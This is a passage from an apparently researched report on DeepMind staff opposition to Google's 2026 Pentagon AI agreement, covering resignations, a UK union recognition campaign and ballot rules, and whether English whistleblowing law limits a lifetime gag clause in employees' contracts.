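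Turner had more success with a legal brief that AI researchers from competing labs submitted in March as an expert opinion supporting Anthropic in court. He recruited eight of the 18 signatories from DeepMind, and Dean signed after Turner contacted him. According to the New York Times, the brief added to some officials' fear that Google would back out again. This is the clearest sign that anyone inside Google affected the negotiations, but any delay was short, since Google signed the deal less than six weeks after the Times report.

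Turner also wanted Dean to have something specific to demand, so he took holiday to write his 25-page proposal. It would have required human control over each use of force and barred customers from using Google's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. A review body of seven senior employees would have advised on government contracts. It could not have blocked a contract, but a yearly report to Google's AI staff would have listed each time Pichai overruled it. Turner tried to make the proposal easy to accept by giving Google Cloud two of the seven seats, capping delays at ten days and including clauses he expected to bargain away.

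On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean and proposed that Dean head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Neither replied to his message. When he reminded them, one sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, and again got no answer. At 11:45 p.m. he learned from a group chat that Google had signed.

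This is Turner's own account, and he acknowledges that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. It still shows how easily a company can avoid acting on this kind of pressure. Nobody with authority over his proposal ever finished considering it, so it never had to be rejected. Throughout March, senior managers also assured him that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal, which made it harder to persuade them that the matter was urgent.

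There is no sign that Dean threatened to leave over the agreement, so Turner's central idea was never properly tested. Dean did leave in August to found a start-up with three other prominent Google researchers, but nothing public connects his departure with the Pentagon. He said that Pichai had held several meetings to try to keep them, so Turner was probably right about how much Google wanted to keep Dean.

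### Resignations

René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, resigned from Google. His resignation became public in June 2026, and his notice period ran until the end of August. "I am a pacifist," he wrote in a statement quoted by Business Today (2026), adding that he would not work for armies engaged in offensive warfare. Better contract terms would therefore not have satisfied him. He also accused management of quietly giving up its goal of becoming carbon-neutral because of the energy its AI models use, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*.

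Turner, by contrast, accepts some military work, and his proposed rules would have allowed missile defence and logistics. He left over the terms Google signed and the promises he thought its leaders had broken. He writes that he would probably have stayed a few more months if Google had refused. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and had no job when he published his account in July.

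Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, criticised the agreement as soon as it became public. IBTimes UK quotes him as being "incredibly ashamed" of his position and wondering how he was supposed to do his work that day. Before he left in October, he wrote an essay, *Trust is not Governance*, which Turner cites as independent support for his own view that Hassabis's involvement in decisions has achieved little. Kirsch's distinctive concern therefore seems to be how Google makes such decisions, and whether its staff can criticise them. His departure is harder to attribute to the agreement alone, because he stayed for more than five months after Google signed it. (Business Today wrongly implied in June that he had already left.)

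When Turner published his essay, Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left over the Pentagon deal. By late October, according to EconoTimes, the BBC was reporting that other staff had left or were preparing to leave. These departures came one at a time, after Google had signed, so the company never faced the sudden loss of a team it needed. Staff who leave also lose their influence inside the company.

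Resigning gives staff more freedom to talk. Turner published his proposal and described months of internal discussions, and Liguori's resignation helped start the dispute over the gag clause. So far, resignations have done more to inform the public than to change Google's contracts.

### The union campaign

Two British unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, are seeking recognition at DeepMind. An employer that recognises a union agrees to negotiate with it as the representative of a group of workers, including those who have not joined. The CWU has a branch for technology workers, and Unite covers many industries. In May 2026 the CWU's members at the lab voted by 98% to seek recognition, and the unions sent Google their request on 5 May.

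That vote was narrower than some headlines implied. The wider staff had not voted, so Google was also correct when it told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize". The request covered about 1,000 people at the London office, though the latest figure is 1,200.

The campaign grew out of concern that Google had abandoned its commitments on weapons and surveillance, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The organisers want employees to have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent body to oversee ethics. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) reports that many organisers were motivated by the Israeli army's use of the technology, while one joined out of worry about authoritarian governments in general, including that of the United States. Liguori took part in the campaign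 before she left. Steinhorn's account of management's motives needs some caution because the article relies on Liguori and two anonymous union supporters, and it appeared in Hard Reset, a newsletter published by The Worker Agency, which campaigns for workers.

Statutory recognition is the UK procedure by which a union can win the right to bargain even if the employer refuses. It works as follows:

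1. The union asks the employer for recognition in writing. Google declined on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that this opened a window of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend.
2. If the talks fail, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, which decides whether the application meets the legal conditions. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026), it accepted most applications at this stage.
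3. The committee invites the two sides to agree on the "bargaining unit", the group of workers for whom the union would negotiate. If they cannot agree, the committee decides.
4. The workers in the unit vote. The committee can also grant recognition without a ballot if most of them already belong to the union.
5. If the union wins, the employer has to bargain with it, and the committee can impose a method of bargaining if the two sides fail to agree on one.

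Seeking recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee can be slow. The same CWU branch is seeking it for the UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The two sides could not agree on which staff the bargaining unit should cover, so the committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to rule on that question alone by 20 November, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). The CWU also applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the committee declared in June 2026 that the union was not entitled to it, according to the committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026).

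In May the CWU expected a formal ballot at DeepMind "in the coming months". On 1 December Steinhorn reported that staff would vote "soon". She gave no date, and there was no result yet.

### How many votes does the union need?

Until this year, a union in a statutory ballot needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the whole bargaining unit. The Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) confirms that the 40% requirement ended on 6 April 2026, so a simple majority of votes cast is now enough. The unions also no longer have to show in advance that most of the workers are likely to support recognition, which they used to do with petitions. The new rule applies to their request to DeepMind because they made it in May.

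In a unit of 1,200 people, the old 40% rule required 480 votes in favour. If 500 people vote and 300 are in favour, the union has 60% of the vote but the support of only 25% of the unit. It would have been 180 votes short under the old rule, but it wins under the new one.

| Votes cast | In favour | Share of votes | Share of the 1,200 | Old rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 60% | 25% | Fails | Wins |
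| 601 | 301 | Just over 50% | 25% | Fails | Wins |
| 800 | 480 | 60% | 40% | Wins | Wins |

The organisers have said they hope more than half the office will vote and most of those voters will say yes. The second row shows the smallest result that would achieve this. Under the old rule, not voting had much the same effect as voting no. If only 500 people voted, the union would have needed 480 of them to vote yes, whereas it now needs 251.

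A win on a low turnout would give the unions the same legal rights as a large win, but less authority. Management has already argued that unions are undemocratic, according to Steinhorn's sources, and could do so again if only a quarter of the office had voted yes.

### Could a union win the right to refuse work?

According to Steinhorn's sources, DeepMind's legal argument is that employees may bargain over pay, hours and holiday but not over which contracts they work on. Google's public position is consistent with this. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had declined to bargain collectively on "pay, hours and holiday". Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, which the two unions circulated, lists the same three subjects.

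Management is largely right about what the law can force it to do. Statutory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays, and the committee cannot order Google to discuss the Pentagon agreement or to let an engineer refuse a military project. The two sides can legally agree to bargain about more. Even if the unions won the ballot, they would still have to get Google to agree to a right to refuse such work.

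DeepMind staff's best leverage is that they are hard to replace. Steinhorn writes that the lab has had no layoffs for years and that its human resources team worries about people leaving. Liguori told her that companies "cannot afford strikes" because models such as Gemini need continuous maintenance, though Liguori was not suggesting that a strike was close.

A strike against a military contract would be legally risky. British law protects strikers only when their dispute is about employment matters such as terms and conditions, not politics. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa, and the Court of Appeal held in *BBC v Hearn* that this was not a protected dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have been protected if the union had asked for a contract term allowing its members to refuse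 such work. DeepMind's organisers want something close to this, although later judges have doubted that a union can turn a political dispute into an employment dispute so easily.

The campaign may already have changed how Google treats its staff. Employees told Steinhorn that management had been "timid" about resisting the campaign, especially after Liguori's resignation brought bad publicity. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google has also agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices. This was a limited concession, because a new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces.

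### Why did staff win in 2018 and lose in 2026?

Contract size explains little about why Google gave up Maven. Google also passed up a $10 billion contract in 2018, citing certifications it lacked as well as the AI Principles. Press reports that year put Maven's value at as little as $9 million, compared with up to $200 million for the 2026 agreement.

Competition explains somewhat more. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms before Google signed, which let Google argue that it was doing nothing unusual. The Pentagon also found other suppliers for Maven, and Google knew in 2018 that refusing would not stop the project. But this time, refusing would have left Google almost alone with Anthropic among the leading American labs.

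Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, blames the labour market. She told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened tech workers, and that companies think AI may be able to replace engineers. Many Google employees fear for their jobs. In July 2026 nearly 100 of them rallied at the company's California headquarters and delivered a petition for job security with more than 4,500 signatures, according to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026). One of their demands was that Google offer voluntary departures before layoffs.

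Thousands of Google employees were still willing to sign that petition, so job insecurity can't be the only reason far fewer signed the military letter. Perhaps employees care more about their own jobs than about the Pentagon, or perhaps most are content with military work. Job insecurity is an even weaker explanation at DeepMind if its researchers are as hard to replace as the organisers believe.

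Laura Nolan also points out that Google cracked down on internal communication after Maven, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. The job-security petition suggests that staff can still organise on a large scale without them. Secrecy about the Pentagon agreement probably hindered staff more. In 2018 employees had months to campaign while the contract was running, and they could oppose a specific use, the analysis of drone footage. In 2026 they had a few days, and the agreement covered every lawful purpose, so they had no single project to campaign against.

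The most persuasive explanation is government pressure. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on two limits, though it had not blacklisted Google for leaving Maven. Turner warned colleagues in an internal memo that Google was likely to give in, because it held many government contracts and faced monopoly cases that the administration could influence. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, made a similar guess in 2025 about why the company had changed its AI Principles, though he said he had no inside information.

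Government pressure does not explain everything, however. Google signed the Nimbus contract in 2021, and it dropped its ban on weapons work a year before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic. Its leaders had been moving towards military customers for some time, and Hassabis defends that as the right choice. Executives were unsure about defence work when staff protested in 2018, but by 2026 they had largely decided in favour of it, and the government was threatening companies that refused. The 2026 protesters had to change the executives' minds and also overcome contract terms that the Maven protest had helped to inspire.

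Still, the comparison may be premature. Google ended its work on Maven by declining to renew the contract rather than breaking it. The length of the Pentagon agreement is secret, but DeepMind's staff may well have a recognised union by the time the agreement comes up for renewal.

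## What does the gag clause forbid, and could Google enforce it?

The gag clause in Liguori's contract still applies after her resignation. English law would probably let her make some of her accusations anyway. Google could in principle sue over the rest, but it would struggle to win much.

### What the contract forbids

Neither Liguori nor the press has published the clause's wording. The best evidence comes from the Washington Post, whose reporters read one DeepMind employee's contract. According to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the Post's findings, the ban continued after the employee left and had no end date. Liguori described her own contract similarly in a BBC interview, which Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes at length.

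The clause binds some of DeepMind's staff in Britain, though Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that nobody has disclosed how many. Google has dropped the lifetime extension for new recruits, but IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that existing contracts remain unchanged. The change apparently affects only what people may say after they leave, so new recruits are probably still forbidden to criticise Google in public while they work there.

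The clause's exact wording could matter in court. It might protect only Google, or also its parent company, executives and products. It might contain an exception for whistleblowing, as many British contracts do. It might forbid "criticism" or only "disparagement"; press reports use both words.

### Is stating a fact the same as criticising?

Liguori defended herself to the BBC by saying that "talking about facts is not criticizing". English courts ask what a contract's words would mean to a reasonable person who knew the parties' circumstances. To disparage a company ordinarily means to belittle it or lower it in people's opinion. Saying that Google signed a cloud contract with Israel in 2021 doesn't do that, and Google could have announced it in a press release. Saying that Google signed after a consultancy had advised it to hold back its AI is also factual, but a reasonable listener would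 take it as criticism, especially in an interview about why the speaker resigned.

Her defence therefore works for neutral facts, which are not the ones she most wants to tell people. It would be much better in a libel case, because truth is a complete defence to libel, while a gag clause normally has no exception for it. English law already lets a company sue over falsehoods, although under the Defamation Act 2013 it must show that a statement has caused it serious financial loss or is likely to. A gag clause therefore mainly adds power over true statements and honest opinions.

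She could also argue that criticism is milder than disparagement. An engineer who calls a safety test too short criticises the test without belittling the company. This argument is reasonable if the contract forbids only disparagement, because Google wrote the clause and a court might resolve any real ambiguity against the company. It could protect a measured complaint about the Pentagon agreement's wording, but it wouldn't protect the word "disgusted". The argument fails if the contract forbids criticism.

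### When the law overrides the contract

Whistleblowing law gives Liguori a better defence than arguments about the word "disparage". The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* added section 43J to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, in *Part IVA Protected disclosures*. The section makes any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer "void in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. Its heading refers to confidentiality, but its text covers "any provision", so it applies to gag clauses too. The words "in so far as" leave the clause in force against everything else the worker might say.

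A protected disclosure must first contain information. In *Cavendish Munro v Geduld*, an appeal tribunal distinguished information, such as a report that nobody has cleaned a hospital's wards for two weeks, from a mere allegation that the hospital is breaking safety rules. The Court of Appeal later warned in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) against treating these as rigid categories, and held that a statement needs enough specific facts to be capable of showing wrongdoing.

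The information must tend to show a kind of wrongdoing listed in statute. *New Whistleblower Protections for Sexual Harassment* sets out the current list, which includes crimes, breaches of legal obligations, miscarriages of justice, damage to the environment, dangers to people's health or safety, and deliberate attempts to hide any of these. Conduct that is merely unethical is not on the list.

The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show such wrongdoing, but the belief need not be correct. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a lecturer who had reported a suspected crime could rely on the law even if the conduct was not criminal.

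Since 2013 the worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. This test excludes most purely private disputes, such as a quarrel over one person's holiday pay. In *Chesterton v Nurmohamed* (2017) the Court of Appeal held that the public interest need not be the worker's main motive. Liguori would pass this test easily, since her concern is a major company's part in endangering civilians' lives.

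The wrongdoing can take place anywhere, break any country's law and be committed by someone other than the employer, so information about Israeli abuses could qualify even if Google had broken no law. Liguori did not lose protection by resigning. The Act's definition of a worker includes people whose employment has ended, and in *Onyango v Berkeley* an appeal tribunal held that the law can protect a disclosure made after the worker has left.

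Parliament has recently strengthened these rules, but in ways that don't help her. Since 6 April 2026 the list of wrongdoing has expressly included sexual harassment, according to law firm CMS's guide *Discrimination and harassment changes*. A wider ban on gagging agreements should follow in 2027, but it will cover only harassment and discrimination. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* says it will not apply to existing agreements.

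### The harder test for going to the press

The law favours disclosures inside the company or to a regulator. The further a worker goes beyond them, the more she has to show:

| Whom the worker tells | Extra conditions |
|---|---|
| The employer | None |
| A regulator on an official list | The matter falls within the regulator's remit, and the worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true |
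| The press, by the ordinary route | She reasonably believes it is substantially true, does not act for personal gain, and acts reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also have told the employer or a regulator already, or reasonably fear retaliation or, where no listed regulator covers the matter, destruction of evidence |
| The press, about an exceptionally serious wrong | The same, except that she need not have told anyone first or fear retaliation or a cover-up |

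The 1998 Act also required good faith, but Parliament dropped that condition in 2013. Liguori's anger at Google therefore doesn't disqualify her.

For the ordinary route, her best argument is that she had already told Google through her letter to the team and the articles she posted internally. But the law requires the employer to have received substantially the same information that later went to the press. A letter to colleagues may not count as a report to the employer, and the passages Breese quotes from her letter contain appeals and questions rather than details of the warnings. The articles may have included those details. She says Google deleted some of the posts, so its records could become important evidence.

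She might instead argue that she feared retaliation. That would have been easier to argue while she worked at Google, because the company can no longer dismiss her, although it can still sue. A court deciding whether she acted reasonably would also consider whether she had followed the company's authorised procedure, and Google would point to its internal channels for raising concerns.

### "Google was warned"

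Liguori's claim to Ette Media that Google was warned about Nimbus is the most likely of her statements to count as a protected disclosure, because it is specific and factual.

The disclosure must still tend to show one of the kinds of wrongdoing listed in the law. Ignoring a consultancy's advice isn't illegal, and the UN principles on business and human rights are voluntary. Liguori would have to argue that the warnings tend to show unlawful conduct by Israeli authorities with Google's help. A warning that abuses could happen may not be enough, since an appeal tribunal held in *Kraus v Penna* that a "likely" breach means a probable one. Her argument would be stronger if she combined the warnings with what has happened since, such as the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion against the occupation.

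The category of danger to health or safety may suit her better because it doesn't require anyone to have broken the law. The text covers "any individual" and has no geographical limit, though Parliament was probably thinking of factories and hospitals. Applying it to civilians in a foreign war would be a new but respectable argument.

Her evidence for this statement is good enough, because Google's leaked papers support most of it. She probably overstated the consultancy's advice, but the law requires only that she reasonably believed her information was substantially true, so the error is unlikely to defeat her case.

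Google could also object that she disclosed nothing, because The Intercept had described the warnings more than a year earlier. The Act partly answers this, because "disclosure" includes drawing someone's attention to information they already know. But that rule fits a nurse reminding her manager about a dirty ward better than a former employee repeating published news to a mass audience, and no leading case clearly settles the matter. Prior publication both helps and hurts her case that she acted reasonably, because she revealed no secret but the public had less need to hear the facts from her.

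If Google's objection succeeded, a former employee who leaked a secret report might have more protection than one who repeated a newspaper's summary of it. That strange result is a good reason for a court to reject the objection, though it doesn't guarantee that one would.

### "Complicit" and "disgusted"

The charge that Google is complicit in genocide is much harder to classify. On its own, it resembles the bare allegation about the hospital. But a court would read it in context, and the facts about Nimbus that Liguori usually presents with it might supply the content it lacks.

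A court would also have to decide what she meant. Moral complicity is not on the statutory list, so an ethical judgement about Google would not qualify, however reasonable. If she meant that Google had helped to commit a crime, the charge could qualify, since genocide is a crime under English law. The UN commission's finding would help her show that she reasonably believed Israel was committing genocide. It would be harder to show that she reasonably believed Google had contributed, because nobody has published evidence connecting a Nimbus tool to a particular killing.

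A tribunal could reasonably decide this either way. If Liguori persuaded it that her belief was reasonable, she would not need to prove that she had told Google first, because genocide is plainly an exceptionally serious wrong.

"I'm so disgusted by Google" expresses a feeling and tells the public almost nothing about the company. Whistleblowing law almost certainly doesn't protect that statement or "no good can be done there", because neither contains information about wrongdoing. The law gives her the most protection for the statement that probably harms Google most.

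### What could Google win in court?

Google would have no contractual claim over a protected disclosure, and suing Liguori over one could expose Google to a legal claim. The law firm Brabners explains that the law protects whistleblowers from "detriment", meaning adverse treatment for what they disclosed. In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that this protection can continue after the job ends.

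Google could ask for damages for a remark like "disgusted". Damages are meant to put Google where it would have been if Liguori had kept her promise, so it would have to prove a loss, such as a customer cancelling or a promising researcher turning down a job. It would also have to show that her remark caused the loss, rather than years of reporting on Nimbus or the departure of other staff. Without such proof, a court would normally award only a token sum.

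In one exception, *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), the House of Lords let the government claim the royalties that George Blake, a former British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, was due for his memoirs. The court stressed that such awards are exceptional, and there is no evidence that Liguori has made money from her criticism. A contract can also set a fixed sum for each breach, but courts refuse to enforce a sum that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. No report says that Google's contracts contain such a sum.

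The more serious threat is an injunction, a court order forbidding her to repeat the criticism. English judges will often enforce a promise not to do something, even without proof of financial loss. Breaking the order could be contempt of court, punishable by a fine or prison.

The right to free expression makes such an order harder to get. It binds the court, though it doesn't directly bind Google, a private company. Under section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998, a judge may not restrain publication before a trial unless the claimant is likely to win at trial. In *Cream Holdings v Banerjee* (2004), the House of Lords held that "likely" usually means more likely than not. When the case involves journalism, the judge must also consider how far the material is already public and whether publishing it serves the public interest. Both considerations favour Liguori. An order also can't undo interviews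 that millions of people may already have seen.

Another obstacle is the public policy doctrine of restraint of trade, under which courts refuse to enforce limits on a person's work that go further than is reasonable to protect an employer's legitimate interests. They would certainly refuse to enforce a lifetime ban on working for competitors. The doctrine may not cover a ban on criticism, since Liguori can take another job without criticizing Google. But a researcher who wants to publish or advise governments on AI safety could argue that the ban restricts her work. If that argument succeeded, the court might delete only the words that extend the ban beyond employment. The Supreme Court approved this kind of editing in *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019).

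Google's most useful precedent may be *Mionis v Democratic Press* (2017). A newspaper settling a businessman's libel claim had promised not to publish certain material about him, and the Court of Appeal enforced the promise by injunction. The judges gave weight to the fact that both sides had settled freely with legal advice. An engineer who accepts standard terms to get a job usually has much less say over them. Still, the case shows that a British court may enforce a promise of silence even when free expression is at stake.

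A dispute at Meta, Facebook's parent company, shows how quickly an employer can act on a gag clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director there, published a memoir in 2025 alleging misconduct and sexual harassment at the company. Meta went to private arbitration, and within days of publication an arbitrator temporarily ordered her to stop promoting the book, relying on a gag clause in her severance agreement. *A Former Facebook Executive Is Suing Meta Over Their Silencing and Retaliation* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that she is now suing Meta. Her case arose under American law and from an agreement she signed on leaving, so it is little guide to Google's chances in London, but it does make Liguori's fear of a lawsuit easier to understand.

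Google has said it will not enforce the clause against people who have left. Even if it had not, suing Liguori would most likely win Google only token damages or a narrow injunction, and would give her accusations a much larger audience.

### Why a weak clause can still silence people

An employee deciding whether to speak can't wait for a judge to rule on all this. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that Google will sue, and that defending the case would cost £150,000. Her expected cost of speaking is then £3,000, and she gains nothing personally in return. But if Google did sue, she would have to find the full £150,000 before recovering any of it. She might get much of it back if she won, because in England the loser usually pays most of the winner's legal costs.

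Liguori would risk little by saying that Google signed the Pentagon agreement. The uncertainty is greatest if she warns that some lawful military use of AI is dangerous, which may be what the public most wants to hear. She would need legal advice before giving that warning, but not to stay silent, because she would have to predict whether a court would find that it contained enough information, that it concerned a listed wrong and that she had a good reason to go to the press.

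One DeepMind employee, quoted by Wilkins, told the Washington Post that if the clause isn't enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people." That is a guess about Google's motive. Companies often copy clauses from old contracts without much thought, and Google may have wanted to protect itself from ordinary grudges. The clause can still intimidate people even if Google didn't intend it to.

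The fear that Liguori described to the BBC seems real, since several of her colleagues would speak to reporters only anonymously. It is less clear how much of that fear comes from the clause. Current employees would have reason to be careful even without it, because they can also lose promotions or their jobs. The clause doesn't silence everyone, though people who decided to say nothing are much harder to count than those who spoke. Liguori and Andreas Kirsch both criticised the Pentagon agreement under their own names while they still worked at Google, and there is no report that the company took legal action against either of them.

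Google told the BBC that staff have safe internal channels for raising concerns. The law also encourages workers to go to their employer first, and many problems are best fixed that way. But internal channels help only if the company is willing to act on the concerns raised, and using them doesn't inform the public about a contract that the company's leaders knowingly signed and intend to keep.

Google's policy against retaliation may not reassure someone who wants to speak publicly either. If Google treats a newspaper interview as a breach of contract rather than as raising a concern, it could discipline them without regarding that as retaliation. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, a spokesperson also said that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Under the written terms of the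 old contracts, staff still bound by them can voice criticism in that dialogue only inside the company, unless whistleblowing law protects what they say.

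## How did staff challenge the clause, and what did Google change?

Within two weeks of Liguori's BBC interview, DeepMind staff in Britain were openly challenging the lifetime gag clause and Google had begun to make concessions. It said it would not enforce the clause against people who had left, and it dropped the lifetime ban from new recruits' contracts. At the start of December it was reportedly still considering whether to change existing staff's contracts.

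### From one contract to dozens of employees

After Liguori told the BBC on 21 October that she could never criticise Google, colleagues in Britain looked up their own contracts, and some found the same ban. Many had accepted it as a condition of getting the job, according to Wilkins. Some had probably forgotten the clause or never noticed it, because people starting a job at an AI lab have little reason to study limits on what they can say about it after leaving.

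Employees then discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. Some criticised it openly and others posted emojis alluding to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Spider's Web. One employee told the Washington Post that dozens of people took part. That is a small share of the office's roughly 1,200 staff, though the clause may bind only some of them. The A.V. Club describes the researchers as "petitioning" their bosses, but other accounts mention no formal petition.

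The Post reported the dispute on 3 November, after interviewing two current employees who wanted to be able to warn the public about AI in general. In International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), one of them calls the technology "really consequential" and says it is changing very fast. Wilkins quotes an employee who says speaking out is often "the only way that people find out about the harms".

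This gave the challenge a wider appeal than Liguori's campaign against military contracts. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" is a distraction, but a colleague who fears that outcome needs the same freedom to speak. So does one who supports the Pentagon agreement but worries about chatbots' effects on children. Andreas Kirsch's post of 21 October had already linked the two subjects.

Google's position has some merit. Spider's Web points out that an employee who criticises a company isn't automatically impartial, and may misjudge a risk or lack the full context. The public might also give a former DeepMind researcher's mistakes more weight than they deserve. But Google can answer its critics publicly. Without the gag clause, confidentiality agreements would still cover its secrets, and it could still sue for libel over seriously damaging falsehoods.

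### What each change is worth

openDemocracy's introduction to Breese's article calls Google's response a "U-turn on silencing ex-staff". The word fits Google's assurance to people who have left, but it makes the overall change sound larger than it was. The value of each measure depends on whether someone still works at Google, has left or is about to join:

| | Current employee | Former employee | New recruit |
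|---|---|---|---|
| Google says it won't enforce the clause against people who have left | No new freedom now; less risk in speaking after leaving | Less risk of a lawsuit, but the ban stays in the contract | Little, because the new contract has no ban after leaving |
| Google drops the lifetime ban from new contracts | Nothing | Nothing | Freedom to criticise Google after leaving |
| Google removes the lifetime ban from existing contracts (reportedly under consideration) | Certainty about speaking after leaving | Nothing, unless Google also releases people who have already left | Nothing further |

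None of these measures lets current employees criticise Google in public. An employee who learned of a danger at work would still have to resign before warning the public, unless whistleblowing law protected the warning. She would lose her salary and any influence she had inside the lab, and her knowledge would soon go out of date. Deleting the whole clause would help, but English law would still require her to be loyal to her employer, even if her contract didn't mention criticism.

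The news about existing contracts comes from Steinhorn, who wrote on 1 December that Google was "looking to retroactively amend" them. She doesn't attribute this to Google, and her sources all support the union. Google might delete the lifetime ban, shorten it to a year or two, or add an exception for safety warnings. With an exception, employees would have to work out whether a particular criticism counted as a safety warning, which is much the same problem they have now.

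### Why a promise is weaker than deletion

Accounts of Google's assurance differ in a way that could matter in court. Breese reports that an executive told UK staff the company "will not enforce" the clause against former employees who criticise it. According to International Business Times, Google says it does not enforce the restriction, while The A.V. Club says it "doesn't plan to". The first is a promise, but the others describe a current practice and an intention, which Google could change without breaking a promise.

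Even a clear promise from Google may not protect staff permanently. Under promissory estoppel, an English court can stop a company from going back on a promise not to use a contractual right if someone has relied on the promise and breaking it would be unfair. An engineer who resigned and published a critical essay while Google's promise stood would have a good defence if Google sued her over it. But a company can often withdraw such a promise for the future by giving reasonable notice, and she might then have to stop criticising Google or risk a lawsuit.

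Google's assurance would protect Liguori less for her first interviews, including what she told the BBC, than for what she said in late November. She gave those interviews before staff heard the assurance, so she can't have relied on it when she spoke. Google is very unlikely to sue her now, since doing so would contradict what it told its employees and the press.

Many contracts also allow changes only in writing. The Supreme Court upheld such terms in *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018), where a business claimed that its landlord had agreed by telephone to reschedule its payments. No report says whether DeepMind's contracts contain such a term. If they do, an executive's remark at a staff meeting would not change them, though promissory estoppel might help someone who had relied on the remark.

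A lifetime ban can also remain in force after the people who promised not to use it have left. An employee who leaves at 30 may want to criticise Google at 60, when new executives might not feel bound by that promise. DeepMind changed leaders in August 2026.

The assurance still has practical value. If it lowered an employee's estimate of the chance of a lawsuit from one in fifty to one in five hundred, her expected cost of speaking in the earlier example would fall from £3,000 to £300. But she would still have to find the full £150,000 for her defence if Google did sue, and her estimate depends on guessing what the company will do years from now. Deleting the ban would remove the need to guess, because Google would have no gag clause to sue on.

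Google would also lose little by deleting the ban if it really doesn't intend to enforce it. Finding every affected contract and getting each employee's agreement could take some time, but that doesn't explain a long delay, since few employees would refuse to give up a restriction on themselves.

### How much did Liguori cause?

openDemocracy introduces Breese's article by saying that Liguori's resignation "led to" the U-turn, whereas Tech Policy Press, in its summary of the same article, says more cautiously that she "helped force" it. Steinhorn says Google is looking to amend the old contracts "as a result of" her public campaigning. Breese and Steinhorn both interviewed Liguori, but neither quotes anyone at Google on why it acted. IBTimes UK says two October resignations, presumably Liguori's and Kirsch's, prompted the contract checks.

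The timing supports the idea that she influenced the assurance. Ette Media says the Post quoted an executive giving employees the assurance, so it probably came by 3 November, at most 13 days after the BBC interview. The Post's article therefore can't have prompted it, although questions from the paper's reporters might have.

Liguori's influence on the new contracts is less clear. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* says Google "recently updated" its hiring terms, and Spider's Web says Google dropped the lifetime ban when it last revised them. Neither gives a date. If Google made the change before 21 October, Liguori played no part in it, and the company had already decided it could manage without a lifetime ban. That would have made it easier for Google to promise former employees that it wouldn't enforce the old one.

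The union drive may also have contributed. Talks between the unions and Google had begun months earlier, and it makes sense for an employer to remove an unpopular clause before its staff vote. But nobody has reported any change to the clause during those months, and Google doesn't seem to have been willing to concede much. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official complained that management treated the talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

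Earlier resignations are less likely to have prompted the challenge. Alex Turner published *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a long and damaging account of Google's leadership, in July, and no reported challenge to the clause followed. He worked in San Francisco, and the reported lifetime clauses are in British contracts, so his account gave London staff no particular reason to check theirs. Liguori gave them one by telling the BBC about the clause as well as the military contracts. Kirsch drew attention to the clause on the same day, but in response to her resignation.

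Liguori probably started the dispute, and without her the assurance would probably not have come when it did. Her disclosure was effective because colleagues checked their contracts, two of them risked talking to the Post, and the union drive gave Google another reason to avoid a fight with its staff.

Google also lost little by conceding, because the right it gave up would have been hard to use in court. This helps explain why a few dozen employees achieved more in two weeks than the hundreds of people who signed against the Pentagon agreement. If Google had refused that agreement, it could have lost a large customer and been treated the same way as Anthropic.

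### OpenAI's retreat in 2024

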